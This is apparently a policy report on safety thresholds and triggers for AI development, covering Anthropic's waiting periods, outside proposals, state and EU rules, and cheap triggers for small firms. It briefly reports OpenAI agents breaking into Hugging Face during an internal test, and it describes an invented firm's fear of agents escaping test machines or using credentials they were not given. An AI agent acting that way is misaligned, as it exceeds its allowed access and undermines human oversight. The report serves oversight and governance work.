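| Wait | Time per generation | Pace compared with before AI | Most generations possible in a year |
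|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 days | 2.0 times | No limit |
| 14 days | 84 days | 1.7 times | 26 |
| 60 days | 130 days | 1.1 times | 6 |
| 90 days | 160 days | 0.9 times | 4 |

In this example, Anthropic's trial removes about a third of the acceleration, while the wait that Amodei proposes for the law removes nearly all of it or more. Both probably do less in practice, because people and older models can keep working on the next generation in the meantime. A wait can still act as a speed limit, as the last column shows, because it takes up a larger share of each cycle as research gets faster. It therefore slows a runaway cycle far more than ordinary progress.

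Two weeks is also a short time to study a new model. An urgent safety test might take days, but retraining the model in response to a finding would probably take longer than the two-week wait.

Some details could weaken the rule. If the clock starts only when training ends, a company could have an unfinished version of the model do research before then. The exemption for safety work is sensible, since the newest model may be the best at finding security flaws, but safety work is not always clearly separate from capability work. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant. Some AI safety experts think even the proposed law would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026).

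### Flexible responses and fixed ones

Amodei's proposed law would also let the authorities block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. This is close to the promise that Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would bind every leading developer. Dropping the promise and proposing the law are consistent if the problem with the promise was that rivals had not made it too.

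The competition argument is much stronger against long pauses than against short ones. A company with a three-month lead that stops for a year will probably fall behind, and from then on its caution affects only its own, less advanced models. Anthropic delayed its training run by six weeks on its own, although Amodei called this substantial given how close together American rivals are. He also thinks that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which would leave room for a delay of weeks. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not panic, though one day's trading is poor evidence about the long-term effect of a delay.

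A second argument for flexibility does not depend on competitors. Nobody could say with confidence whether Anthropic's pace had doubled, and under a rule that stopped all training at exactly that point, the difference between 1.97 and 2 would have decided whether training continued. Such a rule would also have given the company a strong reason to prefer the lower estimate. A company can more easily admit that it has probably crossed a threshold when the consequences are milder.

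On the other hand, a trigger with no fixed consequence only provides information. That has some value, since Anthropic had to consider the question and investors learned the answer. But the company then chooses its response when commercial pressure is greatest, which is what an advance promise is meant to prevent. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the company has kept its word if the policy allows almost any response. Anthropic's own experience supports fixed consequences where the safeguards are feasible, because the company credits its old, stricter policy with making it develop better classifiers.

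A company could commit in advance to a small consequence of meeting its threshold and leave larger ones open. Anthropic could promise, for example, that whenever it meets the threshold it will publish its reasoning within 30 days and start no larger training run for six weeks. Its conduct in November suggests that it can do this without knowing what its rivals will do. Longer delays could still depend on competitors. Six weeks would be too short to make AI research safe, but it would give the company time to decide what to do next and others time to respond.

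The most drastic response, stopping, has no stated trigger. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks he would find this out, or why he would then stop.

### Who decides and who can object

Who chooses the response matters more when the response is flexible. At Anthropic, staff with relevant expertise draft each risk report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They usually make this decision before sharing it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

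The exception is when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that competitors already create. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the report. If Anthropic also considers the risk from the whole industry high, it must describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. This resembles METR's escape clause from 2023, although METR also wanted the developer to alert state authorities.

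The responsible scaling officer has several roles that could conflict. He approves relevant decisions on models, interprets the policy when it is unclear, oversees how the company carries it out, and proposes changes to it together with the chief executive. The board has to approve those changes after consulting the trust.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive each risk report without redactions, and others with normal clearance see a version with few redactions. Until July 2026, everyone with normal clearance was entitled to the full text, but Anthropic narrowed access because the company was growing and some of the information was very sensitive. Staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, either to the responsible scaling officer or to an executive who does not report to him. If the complaint is about the officer, the possible recipients must include a board member.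 Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

Outsiders can criticise but cannot block a decision. The trust can request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, who may publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential information. About once a year, another outside organisation checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but it does not judge whether the resulting decisions were good. Mowshowitz thinks AI companies are doing something useful by letting in the evaluators with employee-like access, but have not given them everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

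The channel for reporting breaches covers only commitments in the policy. An employee could report that Anthropic had failed to publish a risk report on time. But version 3.4 of the policy does not include the six-week delay or the 14-day wait, so if Anthropic shortened either of them, the employee could complain but would have no breach to report.

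## Thresholds proposed or required from outside the company

Anthropic wrote its own threshold for automated research, decided that it had met that threshold and chose how to respond. Outside organisations have proposed thresholds that would apply to every company, and California, New York and the European Union now have rules about the thresholds companies publish. A threshold set from outside is most useful if outsiders can verify that a company has crossed it, which is difficult because the company holds most of the evidence about its automated research.

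### Where routine automation ends

The leading AI companies use AI to write code and run experiments, so they would already have crossed a threshold set at any use of AI in research. Jackson, who directs AI security research at the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine development from true recursive self-improvement, and which "configurations" call for stronger safeguards.

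A question about configurations covers what a company lets a model do as well as what the model can do. Suppose two companies use the same model. At one, the model proposes experiments and a researcher approves each one. At the other, the model picks the experiments, judges the results and starts training its successor overnight. The model's test scores are identical, but only the second company has stopped supervising the research. A threshold that separates the two would have to specify who approves what. An outsider with access to a company's permission settings and approval logs could partly check this.

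The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* says there is broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like". The institute plans to write guidance with developers. That should make the guidance practical, but it also gives the companies a say in how strict it is.

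Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published its *Technical primer* on 30 November 2026. The primer defines recursive self-improvement as the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention. It calls anything short of that "AI R&D automation", including agents that propose and test their own ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so companies have not reached full automation. As a threshold, full automation would come very late, for the same reason as the replacement route in Anthropic's policy.

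The institute's concerns begin much earlier. In a letter to the prime minister on the same day, its leaders warned that AI might produce more code and experiments than people can check, according to Inc. Russia. Companies would then have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any mistakes these missed could affect the next generation of models. According to the letter, the average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Someone who spent an entire eight-hour day reviewing that work would have about 80 minutes for each day's worth. A company could therefore set an earlier threshold at the point where its staff can no longer review a stated share of the work. But outsiders would need the company's records to apply it, and much of the data in the letter comes from the developers' own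 assessments.

The AI Security Institute proposes only voluntary measures for now, although it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that best practice could later inform formal standards. It planned to publish draft standards within weeks, covering risk management, the monitoring of frontier models and openness about automated research.

RAND's *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways AI systems contribute to their own improvement and proposes policies meant to work whether progress is fast or slow. It finds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Either activity would be a natural threshold because an observer could recognise it without measuring the pace of research, but a company might cross that threshold without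 disclosing the system.

Sarma and colleagues also note that companies do not systematically report how much of their research AI has automated, how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI's ideas. The last of these is the hardest to establish. If a model suggests ten experiments and a researcher rejects nine and rewrites the tenth, the result is partly due to each.

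One of their findings is that AI research agents have insider-level access to a company's code, data and models, so an attacker who took control of one could subtly influence future systems. A company therefore has a reason to restrict its agents' access whatever the pace of its research, even long before its progress doubles.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that the discussion puts the line in the wrong place. It separates "weak recursion", where a technology is a key input to its own production, from "strong recursion". AI has long helped to improve AI, and the author fears that policies aimed at recursion in general would treat this ordinary practice as a danger and hold back fields such as biomedicine. But the author supports laws to stop companies from letting AI control the development of its successors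 without practical human oversight. This is close to the institutes' concern about human control, so the disagreement is mainly about how strong a response partial automation should trigger.

### Moving resources away from risky research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, considered the word too vague and proposed turning it into an if-then commitment. Policymakers would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving existing AI to more people, developing new applications, or doing research that makes further automation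 safer.

Suppose a company uses 40 percent of its computing for agents that improve its next model. After crossing a threshold, it might cut this to 25 percent and use the difference to serve customers and test its security. It would still use all its chips and might earn more in the short term. That makes the measure easier to accept than a pause, although the company would give up some of its lead over rivals that had not crossed the threshold. One of IFP's criteria is that any such policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

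IFP gives no number for the threshold in its definition of pacing. It asks whether the threshold should depend on the speed of research or on the capabilities a company is trying to develop, and wants rigorous analysis before anyone decides. It would permit much faster progress than today's. As an example of what pacing might prevent, it describes jumps like the one Claude Mythos brought in cybersecurity happening every day. A threshold that high would guard against a runaway process but would do little about a company that had only doubled its pace.

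An outsider would find it hard to verify that a company had moved its resources, because the same chips can switch between serving customers and training a model within a day. A company could also relabel its research as safety work, much as it could exploit the exemption in Amodei's proposed waiting period. IFP therefore recommends developing technology to verify how companies use their computing, including hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants Congress to give the US government's AI standards centre at least $84 million a year. The centre receives about $10 million, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

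### Putting three companies on one scale

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to make the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind comparable. They propose a common minimum and a shared way to measure it, but each company could set stricter limits. For misuse, they translate capabilities into the harm a model is expected to add each year, which is the number of extra attacks multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage it would do.

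For ransomware attacks and similar intrusions against large companies, for example, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and another 5,000 if the public had access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. They put the success rate at 60 percent because the model took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. At $4 million per successful attack, the added harm would be $12 billion a year (5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million). They make the same calculation for nine other types of attack and adjust the total for how the developer releases the model.

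| Form of release | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the company's service | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion |

The amounts are illustrative because they depend on assumptions that Anterola and colleagues chose. Their estimate also covers only attacks by people and leaves out the benefits of AI for defenders. They estimate almost no harm from internal use, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test with no human attacker.

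The scale still helps show what an auditor would have to check. To bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release would give them. An auditor could ask a company that claimed to have done this how often its identity checks accept impostors and how often users defeat its monitoring.

Anterola and colleagues set their lowest cybersecurity threshold at the first full completion of the simulated 32-step attack, because no model had managed this before 2026. They do not base the threshold on the dollar estimate because, under their assumptions, even a model that never completed the attack would add about $49.9 billion of harm a year, mostly through simple fraud and malware. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text). A fixed limit matters because models succeed more often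 when they use more computing.

They apply this threshold to two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, compared with six of ten for Mythos Preview. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and introduced safeguards. Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold, so the more capable model required no action under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could still take precautions, but it had not promised any for this danger. Under the common threshold, both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards.

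An outsider with access to the models could verify these results by running the same simulation, but the number of attempts would have to be fixed beforehand. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of failing all ten attempts (0.95^10), but only a 21 percent chance of failing all 30. Anterola and colleagues also require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one noisy result does not determine the outcome, but with the type of interval they chose, a single completion always meets that condition.

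Their method does not yet produce a threshold for biological weapons. No single test covers the whole route to a weapon, is still hard enough for current models and has been validated across companies, and past attacks are too rare to substitute for one. The three companies describe their lower thresholds in similar terms, but without such a test they could still reach different decisions about the same model.

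For automated research, Anterola and colleagues compare rates of progress. Anthropic's doubled pace would add 12 months of progress beyond the old trend over a year. OpenAI's fivefold pace for "several months" would add the same if "several" means three, because each month adds four extra months of progress. Anterola and colleagues propose the fivefold pace as the common minimum because it requires the more advanced capability. They think it also fits Google DeepMind's looser wording.

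The measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index or a similar combination of benchmarks. In Anthropic's version, Mythos Preview scored 161, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. This rate of 43.6 points a year is 2.66 times the baseline of 16.4, which comes from two older Claude models. To reach five times the baseline, Mythos Preview would have had to gain about 30 points instead of 16.

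The two companies' thresholds are equivalent only over those periods. A company that only doubled its pace, as Anthropic's own threshold requires, would not cross the common minimum, however long it sustained that pace. The least cautious company is likely to set any minimum that every company can accept, so that minimum is likely to give warning later than the other companies' own thresholds would.

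Outsiders can calculate the result from scores and release dates, which makes this the easiest of the proposed research thresholds to verify. But a company could lower its measured pace by delaying a release. If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for another 134 days, the same gain would have measured as 1.33 times the baseline pace. The result also depends on the index used. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarks suggested a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent ones showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The calculation also does not establish that AI caused the acceleration. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may call for more safeguards whatever its cause.

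### A common line or a company's own

A common minimum addresses a coordination problem. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models and two of them block 99 percent of malicious requests. If attackers can switch to the third, the safeguards at the first two prevent little harm, yet those companies still pay for them and lose some legitimate customers. Each has a reason to relax its threshold to match the least careful competitor. Vague thresholds make this easier because nobody can compare them, so a company can claim to be as cautious as its rivals. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its measures protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

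One argument for letting each company set its own thresholds is that their risks differ. Anterola and colleagues estimate that the same model does more than 400 times as much harm when its weights are published as when only vetted customers have access. A threshold strict enough for a company that publishes weights would therefore be needlessly strict for one that limits access to vetted customers. They partly address this problem by proposing a fixed threshold for extra scrutiny, with safeguards that depend on how the company releases the model.

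Another objection is that outsiders may choose thresholds badly. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* conceded that the public was mostly relying on faith in the companies, but opposed imposing safety standards at that time because its author, who later joined OpenAI, doubted that policymakers could design them well. Tests also go out of date quickly. Models already score about 93 percent on Cybench, a popular cybersecurity benchmark, so a legal threshold tied to it would no longer distinguish between them. A company can replace such a test within weeks, while a legislature might take years.

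These objections apply more strongly to a common threshold than to common measurement. Companies could set different thresholds and still report results from the same tests, with the same computing budget and number of attempts. Outsiders could then see that one company acts at two completions in ten and another at six, and ask the second why its threshold is higher. They could also see which companies had given in to the pressure to match a careless rival, though that pressure would remain.

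*OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks company frameworks could eventually need to become widely mandated safety standards. Auditors, governments or international bodies might then help to apply them.

### What the law asks

Existing rules mostly make companies publish thresholds and follow them, and leave the choice of thresholds to the companies.

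| Rules | Companies covered | Who chooses the thresholds | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million | The company | Counts |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same companies | The company | Counts |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which EU law presumes above 10^25 training operations | The company, within requirements on form | Counts while a company develops a model for release, but may not for a model it never releases |

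SB 53 requires developers to publish their thresholds, explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. Anterola and colleagues summarise catastrophic risk under both state laws as a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In California, the harm has to come from a single incident. A doubling in the pace of research is not such an incident, so a company could comply without setting a threshold for it.

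Anterola and colleagues point out that California penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for missing a shared minimum. A company that promises to act when its progress doubles is therefore easier to penalise than one that promises to act when progress accelerates "substantially". A company may also change its thresholds if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework, so breaking a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy might not violate the law.

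The final text of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Signing the European code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and estimate when their models will reach it. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities signatories should consider. These requirements make a company's thresholds easier to apply than a duty only to publish them would, though two companies could still set the same tier at very different levels.

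The European rules are least clear about internal use. They cover the development of a model before its release, but the AI Act's introductory text suggests that a model does not count as on the market if a company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that this describes a research model it never sells, and a regulator could reply that the model is essential to building the products the company sells. The ambiguity matters because, according to the AI Security Institute's letter, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

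Regulators can learn more than the public about whether a company has crossed a threshold. Signatories of the European code give their frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, which can request more information and run its own evaluations of a model. California receives summaries that the company writes. State officials could learn from a summary that a company's research had sped up, but to check whether the pace had doubled, they would need the kind of internal data that METR saw at Anthropic.

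One of Britain's four principles for an international agreement is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage their risks, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes that the G20 countries will sign the agreement at a summit in November 2027. By then, a company that kept up double its old pace would have made about as much progress as it used to make in two years.

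## Setting triggers in an organisation that does not train frontier models

Most organisations that use AI are far too small to fall under the laws in California and New York, and they could not pay for anything like the laboratory trial with 153 novices. Yet many fine-tune open models (train a published model further on their own data) or let AI agents work in their own and their customers' systems. They need triggers that are cheap to check and leave a small staff enough time to respond.

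### Cheap tests first

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the frontier. It lets them postpone expensive tests for dangerous capabilities as long as their models meet three conditions. The models must score below chosen levels on general benchmarks, such as exam questions, mathematics and short programming problems. They must also score well below both human experts and the leading models of early 2024 on cheap tests related to particular dangers. Finally, the developer must not have specially trained them on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

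Each developer fills in its own levels. For the cheap tests related to dangers, METR gives reference scores to guide the choice.

| Danger | Example of a cheap test | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | ProtocolQA, questions about laboratory protocols | Human expert 79%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
| Cyberattacks | eyeballvul, finding flaws in software | Claude 3 Opus 14.1% |
| Automated AI research | LiveCodeBench, programming problems | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

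If a model exceeds any of the developer's levels, the developer runs the expensive tests. The general benchmarks work as a screen because a model that is poor at most things is unlikely to be an expert in weapons or hacking. The condition on training data covers the main exception, since a model trained on genetic sequences could fail an ordinary exam and still help design a pathogen.

Screening saves money as long as most models stay below the levels. Suppose the cheap tests cost $2,000 per model and the full ones $200,000. If one model in ten goes on to the full tests, the average cost is $22,000 per model. If they all do, it is $202,000, which is $2,000 more than without screening.

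The developer also forecasts how much training computation would take its models past the levels, and keeps its chief executive and staff informed so that the expensive stage does not surprise them. In that stage, it tests for dangerous capabilities with full elicitation, and a committee and an outside organisation decide which capabilities the results rule out. It repeats the tests at least every six months, and whenever a model has four times the effective computation of the last one tested. Anthropic's 2025 policy used the same two intervals.

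Before training a leading model further, the developer must convince the outside organisation that the new version will not cross a danger threshold without the necessary safeguards. If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's capabilities, it halts frontier development. METR warns that this part of the template may be inadequate for companies with the most advanced models. METR's later template (2025) kept the combination of light and full tests, along with safety margins and estimates of when a developer might reach higher levels of risk.

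### Levels that newer models have passed

Magic, which according to Sequoia Capital wants to build an AI software engineer, chose a single benchmark as its trigger. Its policy, as METR quoted it in December 2025, sets the threshold at a score above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run. Once a model exceeds that score, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. If the tests are not ready by then, Magic halts development until they are.

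The halt is the best part of this policy, because it gives the company a reason to prepare. The trigger also adds little work, since a company that sells coding models will run coding benchmarks anyway. But Magic checks the score only when a training run ends, so it could learn that it needs the tests just when it wants to release the model. METR's forecasts would give Magic more notice.

The level itself is out of date. The scores below are for version 6 of LiveCodeBench. The first four come from the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) and the last from Microsoft AI (2026).

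| Model | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct | 24.6% |
| IQuest-Coder-V1-14B-Thinking | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 83.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 84.9% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 87.7% |

The first two models both have 14 billion parameters, and the newer one is well past Magic's level. Any competitive coding model today would be past it too. A trigger like this works only once unless the company has set higher levels in advance.

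Magic's trigger, as METR quotes it, also does not specify which version of the benchmark to use. One large open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, scored 48.6 percent on version 5 and 53.9 percent on version 6, so it would have exceeded the trigger level only on version 6. A company can avoid this ambiguity by writing the version and test settings into the trigger.

METR's template has the same difficulty. A developer that took "early 2024" literally would find almost any good open model of 2026 above its levels, and would have to run the full tests from the first day. METR marks the date as an example, so a developer could move it forward, but being behind the frontier would then be less reassuring. In early 2024, the leading models were still well short of the danger thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its leading model Critical in cybersecurity, and a model could now be far behind that one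 and still be dangerous.

Open models remain behind the best models. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the best open model found 51.5 percent of the known errors in a set of mathematics papers, compared with 77.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*, two open models from February and April 2026 score 144 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the best model scores 173. Neither gap measures how far these models are from a particular danger. A developer would do better to tie its levels to that danger and replace the tests as they become too easy for models.

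G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, relies partly on evaluations of other companies' models. If its model scores lower on relevant open benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitively below a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This takes little effort, but the models suitable for comparison are getting old. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its weapons threshold, so a company using this method would have to compare its model with a weaker one, such as Claude Sonnet 4.

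Microsoft falls between the two groups, as it has the resources of a large company but uses a screening process much like METR's. It checks a model against a set of leading indicators during and after initial training, before deployment, and then at least every six months. Only models that show frontier capabilities go on to a deeper assessment.

### From testing models to reviewing services

In its first framework, the South Korean internet company Naver (2024) aimed to assess frontier AI every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. It suggested computing power as an indicator of performance. If capability doubles every four months, a sixfold increase takes more than ten months, so the sixfold rule would have triggered an earlier assessment only after a sudden leap.

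An organisation can no longer safely assume, as Naver did, that performance usually rises with a system's size. The Decoder reports Alibaba's claim that its Qwen3.6-27B beat a predecessor with nearly 15 times as many parameters on almost every coding benchmark (*Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks*). An organisation that tracked only model size would have expected the smaller model to do worse.

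Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) has since replaced both the fixed testing interval and the performance level that triggered an assessment. Naver now sorts its services by field, breadth of use and likely impact on people. It assesses high-impact services in high-risk fields before launch and evaluates their safety regularly afterwards. For narrow, low-impact services, it takes basic precautions and deals with problems as they appear. Services in between need precautions suited to their context before launch.

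Naver's reason for the change applies to many organisations. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company now builds services for tens of millions of people by combining various models, some from outside suppliers. Naver points out that the same model can pose different risks in different services.

The new approach can catch a service that spreads from a few users to many, because wider use moves the service into another category. But it may miss a change of model. If Naver gave its shopping agent a far more capable model, the agent would still work in the same field and for the same customers, so its category might not change. Regular evaluations might reveal the difference, but the approach doesn't specify any capability that would trigger a new evaluation.

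Naver's framework is the closest of these to one for an organisation that only deploys AI, though Naver also trains its own models. METR set out to compare developers, and all twelve companies in its comparison develop models. The absence of a pure deployer with capability triggers from that comparison is therefore not evidence that none exists.

### How early a trigger has to be

An organisation needs time to test a model properly and put safeguards in place, and the model's successors keep improving in the meantime. The trigger therefore has to be below the dangerous level by the amount that capability will grow during that time. If capability doubles every T months and the organisation needs L months, then:

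trigger = danger level × 2^(−L/T)

Suppose the danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every four months. An organisation that needs eight months to prepare should set its trigger two doublings earlier, at two-hour tasks. The table gives the triggers for other lead times.

| Time needed for tests and safeguards | Doublings in that time | Trigger |
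|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.25 | 6.7 hours |
| 2 months | 0.5 | 5.7 hours |
| 4 months | 1 | 4 hours |
| 8 months | 2 | 2 hours |
| 12 months | 3 | 1 hour |

Two organisations that face the same danger can need quite different triggers, and one that copies the other's trigger may act too late. Small organisations may need an especially early trigger if they have to build strong security. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) recounts a conversation about how the stricter requirements might force an AI company with 30 employees to stop all its other work and move the whole team to security. Painter is METR's policy director and advises companies on such policies.

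A small organisation can have a very short lead time if its response is simple. A firm that can withdraw its agents' access to customer systems in an afternoon can set its trigger with little margin. Preparing such a response is worthwhile even if the firm hopes to use a less disruptive one, because the shorter lead time lets it use more capable models before the trigger applies.

The time between checks also counts towards the lead time, since a model could pass the trigger the day after a check. If capability doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold in the three months between Naver's old assessments and 2.8-fold in the six months between METR's. An organisation that needs two months for its tests and safeguards but checks only every six months has to allow for eight months. This lowers its trigger from 5.7 hours to two. With monthly checks, the trigger would be 4.8 hours.

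### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes steady growth, and mistakes about the rate matter most to organisations with long lead times. If capability doubles every three months instead of four, the organisation with a two-hour trigger has six months before the danger level, although it needs eight. The one with a 5.7-hour trigger has a month and a half instead of two months. If a test makes a model look half as capable as it is, the organisation loses one doubling time, or four months, of preparation.

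It also works only for measures that can keep doubling, such as task length. A benchmark score of 70 percent cannot double, so an organisation that uses benchmark scores would have to plot past scores against time and estimate what a model is likely to score L months before it reaches the danger level.

The biggest problem for an organisation that buys or downloads its models is that its capability rises in jumps. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks* reports Alibaba's comparison of two open models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. Google's model scored 52.0 percent and Alibaba's scored 73.4 percent. A firm that replaced Google's model with Alibaba's would gain about 21 points on this test in a day.

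Suppose a firm's present model can manage tasks of an hour and a half, and its next one can manage tasks of six hours. Switching models takes the firm past both the two-hour and the 5.7-hour triggers at once. If progress then continued at the usual rate, the firm would reach the eight-hour danger level in less than two months.

A firm can remedy this by making the purchase of a new model a trigger. It can then test the model in isolation and keep using the old one for as long as it takes to prepare the safeguards. A frontier developer has less freedom, because it already has the worrying model and must protect the weights. Delaying adoption does not protect a firm from outsiders, however. Criminals could use a newly published model to attack it on the day of publication, so the firm has to prepare by monitoring the best models available to anyone.

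### Three triggers for an invented firm

This example uses an invented firm and invented figures. The firm has 60 employees and sells maintenance software to water companies. It fine-tunes open models to read engineering documents and runs about 20 coding agents, which write much of its software. Its managers fear that an agent will break out of a test machine into a customer's server, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They also fear that the agents will produce more code than anyone can check, and that a serious mistake will reach customers' pumps.

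| | Model trigger | System trigger | Development-process trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Simulated break-ins that a model completes, out of ten that would each take a skilled person four hours | Runs in which agents use a password or file they do not need, out of 50 in a copy of a customer's system | Agent-written changes accepted per reviewer per week, averaged over four weeks |
| Timing | Every month, and before using a new or newly fine-tuned model | Before adding a tool, a permission or more agents | Every week, from the code records |
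| Level | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| Owner | Head of security | Head of customer operations | Quality manager |
| Response | Repeat with 40 new tasks within a week. If the model completes 16, keep it off any machine that can reach a customer until outside testers have approved its isolation | Cancel the change the same day, find the cause, and pass 50 new runs before trying again | Start no new agent projects until more reviewers or better automatic tests are in place |
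| Review date | 1 March 2027 | 1 February 2027 | 1 February 2027 |

The firm's security adviser thinks that a model able to complete an eight-hour break-in could get from a test machine to a customer's server. The firm may wait a month for the next check, then needs a month for outside testing and two to isolate the machines. The time horizon doubles once in those four months, so by the formula the model trigger should be set at four-hour tasks. The trigger is met when a model completes three of ten such tasks. This is lower than the 50 percent success rate usually used for a time horizon, because a test with only ten tasks is imprecise.

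The firm can respond to the system trigger within a day, so it needs almost no lead time and can act on the first failure. Triggers based on what agents do will become more important if Painter is right that it is getting harder to find tasks that show what a model cannot do. He suggests that some triggers might instead use incident reports or data on how people use AI. Even if none of the 50 runs fails, the true failure rate could be almost 6 percent, so the firm also needs to block and log such attempts on the live system.

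The last trigger applies the formula to the firm's own work. Its reviewers believe they can each properly check at most 60 changes a week. They now handle 15 each, that number has been doubling every four months, and hiring and training another reviewer takes four months. The trigger is therefore 30. A larger firm might track more of the automation metrics that Chan and colleagues propose, but this firm can already get the number of changes per reviewer from its code records.

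The weak point is the assumption that the number will keep doubling every four months. *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* (The Decoder, 2026) reports Cognition's statement that Devin's share of the company's own code rose from 13 percent in December 2025 to 89 percent in May 2026, doubling in less than two months on average. If the number of changes per reviewer grew that fast, the invented firm's trigger would have to be 13, and the firm would already be past it. The quality manager should recalculate the rate at every review, and sooner if the firm adopts a better agent.

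### What the checks cost and how often they mislead

The model trigger will produce false alarms. A model that truly completes half of the four-hour tasks would reach three out of ten in about 95 percent of checks, which is what the firm wants. But a model that completes only a tenth of them would also reach three out of ten in 7 percent of checks. Over 12 monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm from the weaker model is about 58 percent.

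False alarms at this rate are tolerable only because the immediate response takes little effort. Repeating the test with 40 tasks and an alarm level of 16 would almost never flag the weaker model. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent would score below 16 about 8 percent of the time, and the next monthly check would give the firm another chance to catch it. If the firm instead had to disconnect its machines after every first alarm, its managers would soon want to raise the level.

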